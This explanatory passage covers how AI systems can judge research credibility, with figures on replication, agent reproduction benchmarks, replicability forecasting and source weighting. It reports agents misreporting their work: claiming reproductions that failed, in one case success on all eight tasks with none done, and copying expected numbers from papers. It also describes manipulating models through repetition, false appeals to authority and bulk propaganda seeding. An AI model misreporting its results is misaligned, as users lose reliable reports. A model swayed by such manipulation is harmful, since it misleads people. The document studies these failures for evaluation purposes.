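The researchers then applied twelve other standards to the same replications, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure came from pooling the original data with the new data, which favors the original finding. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error. A large replication has a narrow margin, so it can confirm that an effect exists but still fail this test because the effect is smaller than first reported. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

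A chatbot that tells a user a finding "failed to replicate" should also say what the new study measured and found. It can do this well because it only has to read and compare two papers.

A failed replication doesn't always refute the original either. SCORE's researchers ask whether a repeat of a 2009 study that showed Americans a picture of President Obama should use Obama again or the current president, which depends on what feature of the picture mattered. In their own results, the replications of 9.7% of the papers gave a significant result in a pattern opposite to the original. If those effects didn't exist, chance should have produced a significant result in the wrong direction only about 2.5% of the time, so some of the effects may be real but differ in direction between places or years.

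### Rerunning the analysis

When no one has repeated a study, a system with code tools can sometimes rerun the analysis if it can get the original data. SCORE found data for only 24% of 600 papers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The researchers reran the analyses from 143 papers and got the published result at least approximately for 74% of them, and precisely for 54%. Those figures were 91% and 77% for papers whose authors had shared both data and code, but 38% and 11% when the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as the census.

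This work is tedious for people, so researchers have tried giving it to AI agents, which are language models that run programs and act on the results over many steps. In mid-2025 the agents did it poorly. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) asked them to grade the reproducibility of 112 social science papers on a four-point scale. The best existing agent was right 21.4% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing.

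In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code behind 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, reproduced 93.4% of 221 tasks and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, reproduced 62.1% of the tasks and got every task right for 35.8% of the papers.

Codex often had trouble with routine setup, such as when the authors' code required software packages that weren't installed or files at a path that existed only on an author's computer. Claude fixed these problems every time.

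These success rates don't apply to an ordinary folder of research files, because the researchers had run everything by hand beforehand and kept only results that came out the same three times, apart from ten tasks where something essential was missing. To keep the agents from relying on memorisation, they removed titles and authors from the files. Claude could work out the title, authors, journal and year for only 11.1% of the papers, and neither agent did noticeably worse on papers published after its training data ended. Removing the names seems to have been worthwhile, since on an older set of social science tasks both agents scored 100% with the names visible, but Claude scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5% without them.

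When given only the files, both agents correctly reported that none of the ten impossible tasks could be done. The most troubling result came when the researchers added the published paper. Claude's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to take the expected numbers from the paper. Ten tasks is a small sample, but people who ask a chatbot to "check this paper" will usually attach it.

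### Working without the authors' code

Rebuilding an analysis from the written description is a stricter test because it also checks whether the paper explains what its authors did. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods for 48 papers, with the results removed. The agents' estimates had the same sign as the published ones in 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the agent. Always guessing "positive" would have matched the sign in 68% of cases. The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, produced estimates within the original margin of error over 80% of the time.

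Some of the failures occurred because the papers were unclear. One paper didn't explain how its data recorded party membership. Claude assumed that the code for Democrats was 100, while the GPT-5.4 agent correctly chose 200. A human checker could have asked the authors. A language model that diagnosed the errors attributed more of them to vague papers than to careless agents, but people who audited a sample of 49 diagnoses agreed with only 33.

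A single run is also not fully dependable, because repeating it can change the estimates. When Kohler and colleagues ran the same agents on the same papers again, between 25% and 32% of the compared estimates differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors, about half the width of a 95% confidence interval. The overall grades for each table varied less.

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 180 SCORE studies and got usable estimates for 169. Claude reached the original conclusion in 80% of these, but came within 0.05 of the original effect size in only 24%, measured in Cohen's d (the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores). GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, a model with downloadable weights, did about as well.

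On 82 of the studies, Holtdirk and colleagues could compare Claude with human analysts. Claude agreed with the original conclusion in 95% of them, and the human analysts in 83%. This doesn't make Claude the better analyst, because it was told to test the paper's claim and could read the paper's answer, while the human analysts may have chosen their own methods. Claude's estimates were moderately correlated with the published ones (0.46) and hardly at all with the human analysts' (0.11). An auditor who leans towards the published answer will miss some of the paper's errors.

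Outside social science the rates are much lower. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) set 93 tasks across 12 research areas, many of which needed specialist simulation software. The best of ten agent set-ups fully reproduced 13.98% of them. The agents often built a plausible model and ran it, but did poorly at checking whether the output supported the claim. In machine learning, *RECLAIM* (2026) confirmed 73 successes in 400 attempts, and only 13 in the 132 attempts where the original authors had released no code.

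The agents in *RECLAIM* themselves claimed 128 reproductions rather than 73, though they also overlooked some genuine ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when it had succeeded at none. A user should ask for the program and its output, and treat the agent's summary as another unverified source.

A low reproduction rate does not show that the papers were wrong. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that AI agents tested papers chosen for talks at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. Of 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight. Some of the shortfall must come from the agents, and the count alone can't separate their failures from errors in the papers.

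### Why a successful rerun is weak evidence

Suppose ten of the 25 patients in Jane's article improved by luck. Anyone who reruns the analysis will find the same ten patients. Both the rerun and the checks on printed numbers would also succeed if somebody had invented the patients. The rerun can catch a mistake made between the data and the published table, but it adds no information about other patients.

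In a hypothetical example, 95% of real findings pass a rerun, and so do 85% of false ones, because coding errors cause only some false findings. A successful rerun has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.1, so it raises a reader's confidence that a finding is real from 50% to 53%. A failed rerun is more informative. It is three times as likely for a false finding as for a real one, so it lowers that confidence from 50% to 25%.

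In the SCORE project, measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, so a paper that passed one check was not much more likely to pass another. Holtdirk and colleagues found that Claude recovered the published effect more often from the original data than from data that replication teams collected.

A tougher version of the check analyzes the same data in a different way. Competent researchers may disagree about which participants to exclude or which other factors to allow for, and a finding that depends on one such choice is fragile. SCORE had at least five analysts reanalyze the data from each of 100 papers. About 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% came within 0.05 of the original effect size.

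Agents can now run hundreds of variations at little cost. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) did this for finance papers and found that, on average, about 24% of the alternative analyses supported the published result. That figure is tentative. After the last round of automated auditing, 108 serious problems, 14 of which could change the estimates, remained across 69 papers. The researchers ran the process only once per paper, and most of the papers were probably in the models' training data. The human and machine projects also covered different fields and chose their alternative analyses in different ways, so the gap between 74% and 24% is weak evidence about which is right.

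### Using the replication rate for similar studies

A system that has no replication and no data can still estimate how often findings of the same kind hold up. It should start from this base rate and adjust it for any further evidence.

The New York Times describes two earlier replication projects, one on 100 psychology papers and one on 50 cancer experiments with animals and human cells. Grens's *Latest Effort to Replicate Psych Studies Yields 62 Percent Success* covers another, on 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science*. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports the newest replication rate, from a project on health behaviour.

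| Project | Rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 psychology papers (early 2010s) | 39% | The replication team's own judgement |
| 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 62% | A significant effect in the same direction |
| 50 cancer biology experiments (2021) | Under half | Meeting at least three of five statistical criteria |
| SCORE, 164 papers (2026) | 49.3% | A significant effect in the same pattern |
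| Health behaviour, 41 claims (2026) | 46% | Not given in the competition results |

The replication rates are closer together than the differences in method would suggest. A reasonable starting estimate is therefore that a positive result in a well-known social science journal has a 50% chance of being real. If SCORE's replications had 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a success rate of 49.3% would imply that (0.493 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 52%, of the original findings were real.

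Knowing a paper's field is of limited help in predicting whether its findings will replicate. SCORE's replication rates ranged from 42.5% to 63.1% across six disciplines, but each discipline had so few papers that chance could easily explain the differences. The type of study may matter more. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019) found that sample size and effect size helped predict replication, as did whether the claim concerned a single cause or an interaction between two.

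None of these projects is a good match for Jane's article. The SCORE teams could only attempt what was feasible, and their papers came from 54 well-known journals, so no one knows the rate for predatory journals. The cancer project tested laboratory findings, not treatments in patients. A chatbot that quotes a rate to her should name the studies it came from.

### Predicting replication from the text

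Papers that won't replicate may read differently from those that will, which could help a program do better than a flat rate. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues, in *The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science*, examined 299 replications and found that the wording of the original paper helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for the study's design, results and authors.

Yang, Youyou and Uzzi published the best-known early model in 2020. An earlier summary of the work, *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence*, describes training it on 96 replicated studies and testing it on 317 others. The model's AUC was as high as 0.78. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random finding that replicated above a random one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. According to the summary, the model beat individual reviewers and matched prediction markets,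 in which people bet on the outcomes. The 2019 model based on sample and effect sizes had an AUC of 0.73 and correctly predicted 71% of replication outcomes, so reading the text may have improved predictions only a little over using a few basic numbers.

SCORE was partly an attempt to turn this into a working tool. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that three AI systems failed to tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The teams had designed the systems to predict experts' opinions, and the systems did that modestly well. The experts were better at predicting replication, with 76% of their forecasts correct under one method and 78% under another.

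The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition in three rounds. Teams gave each claim a probability of replicating, and the organisers graded them by the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who knows nothing and always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

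| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate overall | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth | – | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth | – | 33% | 29% |

In round 1, the gap between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths of claims was only four percentage points. Median accuracy rose from 51% in round 1 to 63% in round 2, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds. This is still below the 70% in the worked example. Being in the top-rated fifth multiplied a claim's odds of replicating by about 2.9 in round 2 and 1.8 in round 3, compared with 18 for a good replication. The organisers wrote in the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* that automated forecasts would need to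 score consistently below 0.20 to be useful in practice.

Round 3 is the most interesting because its replication results were the newest, so models were less likely to have seen them in training. The first two rounds used SCORE's replications, which teams in round 3 could train on. Round 3 used the health behaviour project, whose replication teams had until 31 January 2026 to finish, according to the Center for Open Science's *Health Research Replication Initiative Launches*. Seven teams did worse than a constant guess in round 3, possibly because their models hadn't seen the results. The organisers suggest that the teams had grown used to a replication rate about ten points higher. Chance could also explain much of the result, since the round had only 41 claims.

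Leaked answers are a more obvious risk in tests that use famous replications. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had models play the participants in 14 studies that other teams had already replicated, nine successfully. They then checked whether the models' answers showed the original effect. The best model, Mistral 7B, got an F1 score of 77%. The replication results were public, so they could have been in the models' training data. Also, if F1 here measures the detection of successful replications, always answering "replicates" would have scored 78%.

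People who bet money on whether a study will replicate don't do dramatically better. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and results, and concluded that running the replication is much more informative. Perhaps the paper doesn't contain the information needed to predict the result. Two equally careful reports of small experiments can read the same even if one team got its result by chance.

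### Forecasting the result of a study

A model can also forecast a study's results without seeing them. If the forecast differs sharply from the reported results, that is a reason to re-examine the study.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites the most prominent work of this kind, published by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues in *Nature* in 2026. In their 2024 preprint, GPT-4 simulated Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments, and its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that were still unpublished and so could not have been in the training data. This is strong evidence that the model wasn't only remembering, but it concerns how people respond to survey questions, a subject on which the training text is unusually rich. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment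 effects* (2026) gives a related warning in its title: a model may produce answers that look like a real survey and still get a treatment's effect wrong.

PsyPost's *Large language models outperform experts in predicting neuroscience discoveries* describes a test called BrainBench, where models beat human experts at picking the real abstract over a copy with altered results. The right answer is whatever the authors published, so a model that has learned what kinds of findings a field publishes would get credit for predicting one of that kind even if it was false. This makes BrainBench a poor guide to whether models can spot results that won't replicate.

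Writing the forecast down before anyone knows the result is the cleanest safeguard against leaked answers. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up that sells its forecasts, gave Reuters predictions for several drug trials in July, Emirates 24/7 reports, and five of the first six proved correct. It correctly forecast that a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy would fail, though Novartis's chief executive had expected the drug to earn billions, but it wrongly forecast success for another Novartis drug. Someone tossing a coin would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time. The company describes its method as a simulation of human bodies built on DNA sequencing, so even a long run of successes wouldn't show what a model can learn from text.

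### Asking whether later work relied on the finding

Researchers sometimes test a finding without meaning to, by building on it. If a hospital used the infusions from Jane's article to choose a dose for a larger trial, and patients on the higher dose did better, that result would be hard to explain unless the infusions had some effect. A paper that only mentions the article in its introduction would read the same whether or not the infusions worked, so the mention has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

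Counting citations therefore doesn't help. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi found that papers that failed replication spread as widely as papers that passed.

Errors can persist even in a heavily used source. Qazinform describes a chemist, Sebastian Pios, whose AI model's predictions kept differing from the boiling points in a standard reference database more than 75 years old. He checked the original papers and found that the database was wrong, in some cases because it had carried over poor measurements from century-old studies. Chemists had consulted these numbers for decades, but looking up a boiling point doesn't test it. The model exposed the errors because its predictions depended on many other measurements being right.

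The best substitute for replication is evidence that capable people have tried to overturn a finding and failed. In 1953 the geochemist Clair Patterson dated the Earth at 4.5 billion years, well over a billion years older than earlier estimates. He recalled that some of the ablest critics in the world "worked their hearts out to prove I was wrong", and they failed. A model can learn about such attempts from the written record without making any measurements itself.

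A finding's long survival is weaker evidence that it is right if nobody has tested it. Archaeologists dated a hunting camp at Monte Verde in Chile to about 14,500 years ago, and the date stood for decades. Nearly 50 years passed before an independent team checked it. In March 2026, that team concluded that people had lived there between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago, which the original researchers dispute. Until then, a chatbot asked about the site could have found many books that relied on the older date but no independent attempt to repeat the work behind it.

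## Weighing sources that disagree and stating confidence

Suppose a chatbot searches for vitamin infusions and finds a journal article reporting that they shrank tumours and a cancer hospital's page advising patients against them. The model may also have learned information in training, from textbooks or clinics' advertising, that favours one side. It has to choose an answer and how firmly to state it.

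### Two kinds of conflict

A document given to a model can contradict what the model learned in training. The model should keep to its training if the document is a forgery, but should accept the document if it is a retraction notice from last month. A model that always favors its training, or always favors the document, will get one of these cases wrong.

Two documents can also contradict each other on a question the model's training didn't cover. The model can then use only the documents and any information it has about their sources.

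The odds rule applies to both conflicts. Stored knowledge supplies the prior odds, and each document supplies a likelihood ratio. If the article multiplied the odds that infusions work by 1.2, and the hospital's page divided them by 4, the two together would multiply the odds by 1.2 ÷ 4, or 0.3.

### Which kinds of source models prefer

*Whose Facts Win?* isolates the conflict between documents by asking about people, buildings and companies that don't exist. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose. The researchers first showed the tables without sources. They then credited each table to an invented source: a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media user. They tested 13 models with downloadable weights, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, on 7,440 pairs of tables, in both orders because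 models tend to favour one position. For each pair they calculated:

source preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

If a model gave answer A 50% without sources and 70% when an agency backed A and a social media user backed B, its preference for the agency would be 20 percentage points.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Overall, the models ranked government first, newspapers second, and people and social media users last, and 11 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Follower count is a poor guide, since a popular account is no more likely to know where a stranger was born. Academic titles, age and sex had only weak effects.

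The researchers also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preference was in the same direction as their choices but stronger. In 38 it was the reverse. A model's rating of an outlet is therefore an imperfect guide to which document the model will follow.

In another version, the models could answer "Can't be answered", which was reasonable because both tables were invented and the models couldn't check either, but most seldom chose it. The three OLMo 2 models gave it a probability of 1.3% or less. Only two of the 13 models ever gave it a probability above 50%, Qwen2.5 14B when the tables had sources and Qwen2.5 32B when they didn't.

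### How repetition reversed the ranking

The researchers then set a government agency against social media users and varied how often the users' claim appeared.

| What the model saw against one government table | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table that named two users | 6.2 points |

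In the first two arrangements, every model switched to the users' claim. In the third, they kept their preference for the government. The models were swayed by a second copy from the same person, which should have counted for nothing, but not by a second person, who might have counted for something. When a table with no source appeared twice, the models mostly preferred it to a table with a source.

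Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, though usually too little to restore the original ranking. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a similarly small gain from a different instruction. When GPT-OSS 20B first judged how trustworthy its documents were, its score on a test of common misconceptions rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

The remedy in *Whose Facts Win?* changes the model itself. The researchers made two copies of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study. The first copy stayed fixed and saw each conflict without repetition. The second saw the same conflict with one table repeated, and training pushed its answer probabilities towards those of the first. A smaller part of the training kept the two copies in agreement when nothing was repeated:

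training loss = 0.2 × (mismatch without repetition) + 0.8 × (mismatch with repetition)

This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The largest cut came in tests of government tables against unattributed ones, where the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The training examples had used only newspapers and named people, so the improvement extended to new kinds of source.

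However, this result comes from one small model choosing between tidy tables, and the researchers admit that deleting the duplicates would have worked just as well there. On the web, a second page that repeats a claim is usually a paraphrase, but occasionally it reports the same finding from a second laboratory. A model that learned to ignore every repeated claim would therefore also ignore real corroboration.

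### What a second and third report are worth

Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. Three sources report it, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are independent, the calculation is:

1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, or about 87%

If the second and third copied the first, they have a ratio of 1:

1/4 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 0.75, or about 43%

An assessor often doesn't know whether the sources copied. Suppose each source would publish the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false, a copier always repeats what it copies, and there is an even chance that the other two reports are copies. The probability of seeing three matching reports is then:

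- if the claim is true, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6³ = 0.408
- if the claim is false, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.104

The ratio is 3.9, which gives a probability of about 50%. This is much closer to 43% than to 87% because copies always match and independent sources often don't, so three matching reports are evidence of copying. Even if the chance of copying were only 10% beforehand, the probability would be 70%. Tracing the reports to their origin can therefore be more useful than finding a fourth one.

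The *Cureus* article that cited the bixonimania preprints was a copy in this sense. According to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, the journal retracted the article after the hoax came to light.

### Whether models notice a shared origin

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small models the same 160 words from one document, either as one record or as four records of 40 words. Splitting the text raised the probability share of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered the share by 9 to 32 points. A search tool that cuts long pages into pieces could raise the share in the same way without anyone intending it.

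Liu and colleagues also prove that no program can always recover the origins from the text alone. Four identical news items might come from one press release or from four reporters who saw the same event. If the text is the same in both cases, the system needs other evidence, such as bylines, dates or records of who owns the sites.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GraphEcho*, tested models that did have information about origins. They placed invented claims in a network of linked records, where a model could reach a study through its results, its conclusion or a table. The accompanying table shows the probability that each model gave to a claim. Correct reasoning would give the same probability in the first two columns and a higher one in the third.

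| Model | One study, one route | One study, five routes | Five studies, one route each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

When five routes led to the same study, Qwen3-4B treated them almost exactly like five separate studies. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did better, although repetition oddly made them less confident. Qwen3-8B also counted one source as five, so its confidence did not match its count. Training Qwen3-4B to avoid repeats raised its accuracy on invented claims by 41.5 points, but its accuracy on real scientific claims fell. It also learned to stop early and missed sources it had previously found.

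Results from real web pages are similar. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 15,058 web documents on 1,635 disputed questions and gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers. Paraphrases of a single document changed the answer more often than distinct documents did, by 6 to 12 percentage points depending on the model. When distinct documents did change an answer, though, it took fewer of them on average.

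Naphade then asked Llama 3.1 70B which document had influenced its answer most, and checked by removing the documents one at a time. The model named the right document for 26% of questions, compared with around 11% for picking at random from about nine documents. If a chatbot tells Jane that it relied mainly on the hospital's page, that is weak evidence about what produced the answer.

### How the wording of a claim changes the response

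The tone of a statement can also influence a model. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, wrote 3,462 false statements in 19 ways each, such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and "My brother believes the capital of France is London". They counted only facts that a model had answered correctly beforehand, and then measured how often it switched to the false version:

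context-following rate = answers that follow the statement ÷ (answers that follow the statement + answers that follow stored knowledge)

Across 16 models with up to about 30 billion parameters, commands, formal language, emotional appeals and appeals to authority were more persuasive than average. Surprisingly, the tone people use with small children was too. Weak wording such as "might be", reports of someone else's belief, counterfactuals and questions were less persuasive.

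Some of this behavior is sensible. A brother's opinion about France deserves less weight than an encyclopedia, and a model that goes along with "Suppose London is the capital" may be accepting the premise. But anyone can write in a formal tone, and the appeals to authority were false. "According to the World Factbook" swayed models' answers even though the World Factbook lists Paris as the capital. A model with search should look up what the named authority published before giving the claim more weight.

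Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false statements less than smaller ones did. Most models also followed them less after post-training, but Qwen3-8B followed them more. The statements were single sentences from templates. All were false, so the test always counts resistance as correct and can't show whether the larger models would also have resisted a true correction.

### Networks of sites that repeat one another

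The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the newspaper, shows why origins matter in practice. Digi24's *Cele mai populare chatbot-uri de inteligență artificială din lume*, a Romanian report on a March 2025 NewsGuard audit, describes the network as about 150 seemingly independent sites aimed at 49 countries. The sites do no original reporting and republish content from Russian state media, government agencies and pro-Kremlin commentators. NewsGuard put their output at 3.6 million articles in 2024.

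If all 150 sites carried a claim and a system treated each as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, it would multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 1.6 million. It should multiply them only by the likelihood ratio of the original source.

Other pages then add to the apparent agreement. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia pages and chatbots' answers cited the network's sites. Even if a model gives the original site little weight, the same claim may appear on a page to which it gives more.

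Researchers disagree about how often this reaches users and why. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* suggests the cause is "LLM grooming", in which someone publishes falsehoods in bulk so that models will learn or retrieve them. The article calls this a potential intent because it is inferred from the network's behaviour. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) argues instead that chatbots cite these sites mainly when a topic has little reliable coverage, a gap known as a data void.

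The two sides' tests gave very different rates. The table includes NewsGuard's later audits of false claims in the news, from *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

| Test | What the testers used | Share of answers that repeated or supported the claim |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 claims from the Pravda network, 10 chatbots | 33% of 450 |
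| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 prompts, 4 chatbots | 5% of 416 |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 claims in the news, 10 chatbots | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 claims in the news, 11 chatbots | Over 28% |

Much of the gap probably comes from the questions. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) explains that NewsGuard asks about each claim in three ways: neutrally, in a leading way that assumes the claim is true, and as someone trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Ordinary users mostly don't do the third. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* also criticizes NewsGuard's March report for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard sells its data to AI companies, so it benefits when the problem looks serious.

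The August 2025 figure was up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise to chatbots refusing fewer questions and gaining the ability to search the web. A chatbot that declines to answer can't repeat a falsehood, so part of the increase came from answering more questions. Because an audit uses only ten claims, a harder set could change the rate by several points.

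The data-void study is limited because it used only 13 prompts on a single day. Its most useful result is that all 34 answers citing the network came from prompts taken from NewsGuard or written to match obscure Pravda stories, and none were among the 96 answers about widely debunked claims. The researchers take this as evidence against grooming, since they would expect a successful campaign to affect answers to all kinds of prompt. But a campaign would also do best where it had the least competition, and they acknowledge that someone can create a data void deliberately, so grooming and data voids are compatible explanations. The results show that the danger is greatest for obscure questions.

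A newer test on current events was more encouraging. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them. All of the chatbots rejected the premise of a question that asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the six chatbots tested did better than the ordinary links from four search engines. The AI summaries above those links did worse. The test used prominent stories that reporters had already covered, so we can't infer from the result how the same chatbots would handle an obscure one.

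### Invented facts in AI answers

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how little it takes to fill a gap in the available sources. He published a page on his own website claiming to be the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. A second made-up claim, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, appeared in Google's summary while he was being interviewed. The answers must have come from live search rather than training, because they appeared so quickly.

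Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone had ever searched for the topic, so Germain's page had no competition. His result is therefore a poor guide to how chatbots handle a question that thousands of good pages address. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take his title with a page of her own, the AI still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other pages now mentioned his claim, including his own BBC article, which would mean that an article calling the claim false helped keep it in the AI's answers.

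The error didn't last everywhere. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), dated 25 February, quotes the chatbot Grok calling the article deliberately fake. This suggests that a correction can reach a chatbot as quickly as a false claim, though one anonymous comment is weak evidence.

Germain found the same weakness in questions where money or health was at stake. He mentions reviews of a medical product that came from a fake study by its maker. He also describes a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a page where a company ranked itself first. Jane's question is closer to these cases than to the one about hot dogs, since few people search for one particular infusion and clinics have a reason to write about it.

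### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how the two companies want their models to behave. Both say that a model should be honest about its uncertainty and should treat instructions inside a web page or other document as information, without automatically obeying them. The second rule protects against a page that orders the model to recommend a clinic, but not against one that lies about the clinic's results.

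These are aims, and the tests above can't show whether training on such guidance works, because none of them compares a model's behaviour before and after that training. NewsGuard's January 2026 audit included Claude and ChatGPT, but its 28% is a combined rate for 11 chatbots, so it doesn't show how either one performed.

### Deferring to institutions or judging the argument

A model could avoid many of these errors by siding with established institutions. A cancer agency can read every trial, question the investigators and employ statisticians, while a chatbot usually has only a few pages of text. If repetition, a formal tone or the way software splits a page can change the chatbot's verdict, its own reading of an argument is unreliable. Deferring to institutions also limits what a forger can gain by writing well.

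But institutions make mistakes and sometimes have interests of their own. The ethics statement in *Whose Facts Win?* says that trust in institutions is generally good, but that lobbyists can capture them and that people with little power may be more credible about their own circumstances. Preferring government sources is a particular problem because the Pravda network republishes material from a government. The agencies in the experiment were fictional, so the models favoured a type of source without evidence that it was honest.

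A source's knowledge of the subject can also matter more than its type. *Whose Facts Win?* describes a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A rule that ranked newspapers above individuals would have wrongly favored *Pravda*.

Whether a model should rely on a source's reputation or judge the argument itself depends on what it can check. If a critic shows that a hospital's leaflet misquotes a trial, or that a percentage is impossible for the number of patients, the model can verify the error and shouldn't excuse it because of the hospital's reputation. If the critic's case depends on what happened to patients in a clinic, the model can't verify it, however well the critic writes. It should then lean towards the body that had access to the evidence, provided that body examined the question.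 If an agency has never studied infusions, for example, the model shouldn't treat it as having found against them.

### An answer that shows its checks

A chatbot's stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often the chatbot is right. About 80% of the claims it states with 80% confidence should turn out to be true. The chatbot should also give the reader enough detail to see what the figure depends on.

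Suppose Jane asks whether vitamin infusions shrink breast tumours. In this invented case, a chatbot with search finds the article, a clinic's page and two blog posts that cite it, and a national cancer agency's review of earlier trials that found no benefit. The previous section took 12% as a starting point for an unproven cancer treatment, which is odds of 0.136. Journals on Beall's list accepted Bohannon's flawed paper in over 80% of their decisions, so publication in such a journal has a ratio of at most about 1.2. The article has no comparison group and adds little beyond that. The clinic and the blogs copied it, so their ratio is 1. Assume the agency's finding is four times as likely if infusions don't work:

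0.136 × 1.2 × 1 × 1/4 = 0.041, or about 4%

The factor of four is a guess. With a factor of two the result would be about 8%, and with ten it would be under 2%. Reporting "4%" would suggest precision that isn't there, but "under one in ten" holds for all three. The chatbot could answer:

> These infusions probably don't shrink breast tumours. I'd put the chance that they do at under one in ten, though a good randomised trial could change that. The only study I found that reports a benefit is an article in *Annals of Infusion Oncology*. It describes 25 patients, ten of whom improved, and has no comparison group. A clinic's page and two blog posts also recommend infusions, but they all rely on that article, so I counted them as one source. The national cancer agency reviewed earlier trials and found no benefit. The journal's website is genuine, but the journal is on Kscien's watch list. I found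 no retraction of the article, and its percentages are possible for 25 patients. I couldn't open the Cabells watch list or see the patients' records, and I found no attempt to repeat the study. I haven't checked whether infusions interfere with your other treatment, so I'd suggest asking your oncologist before having one.

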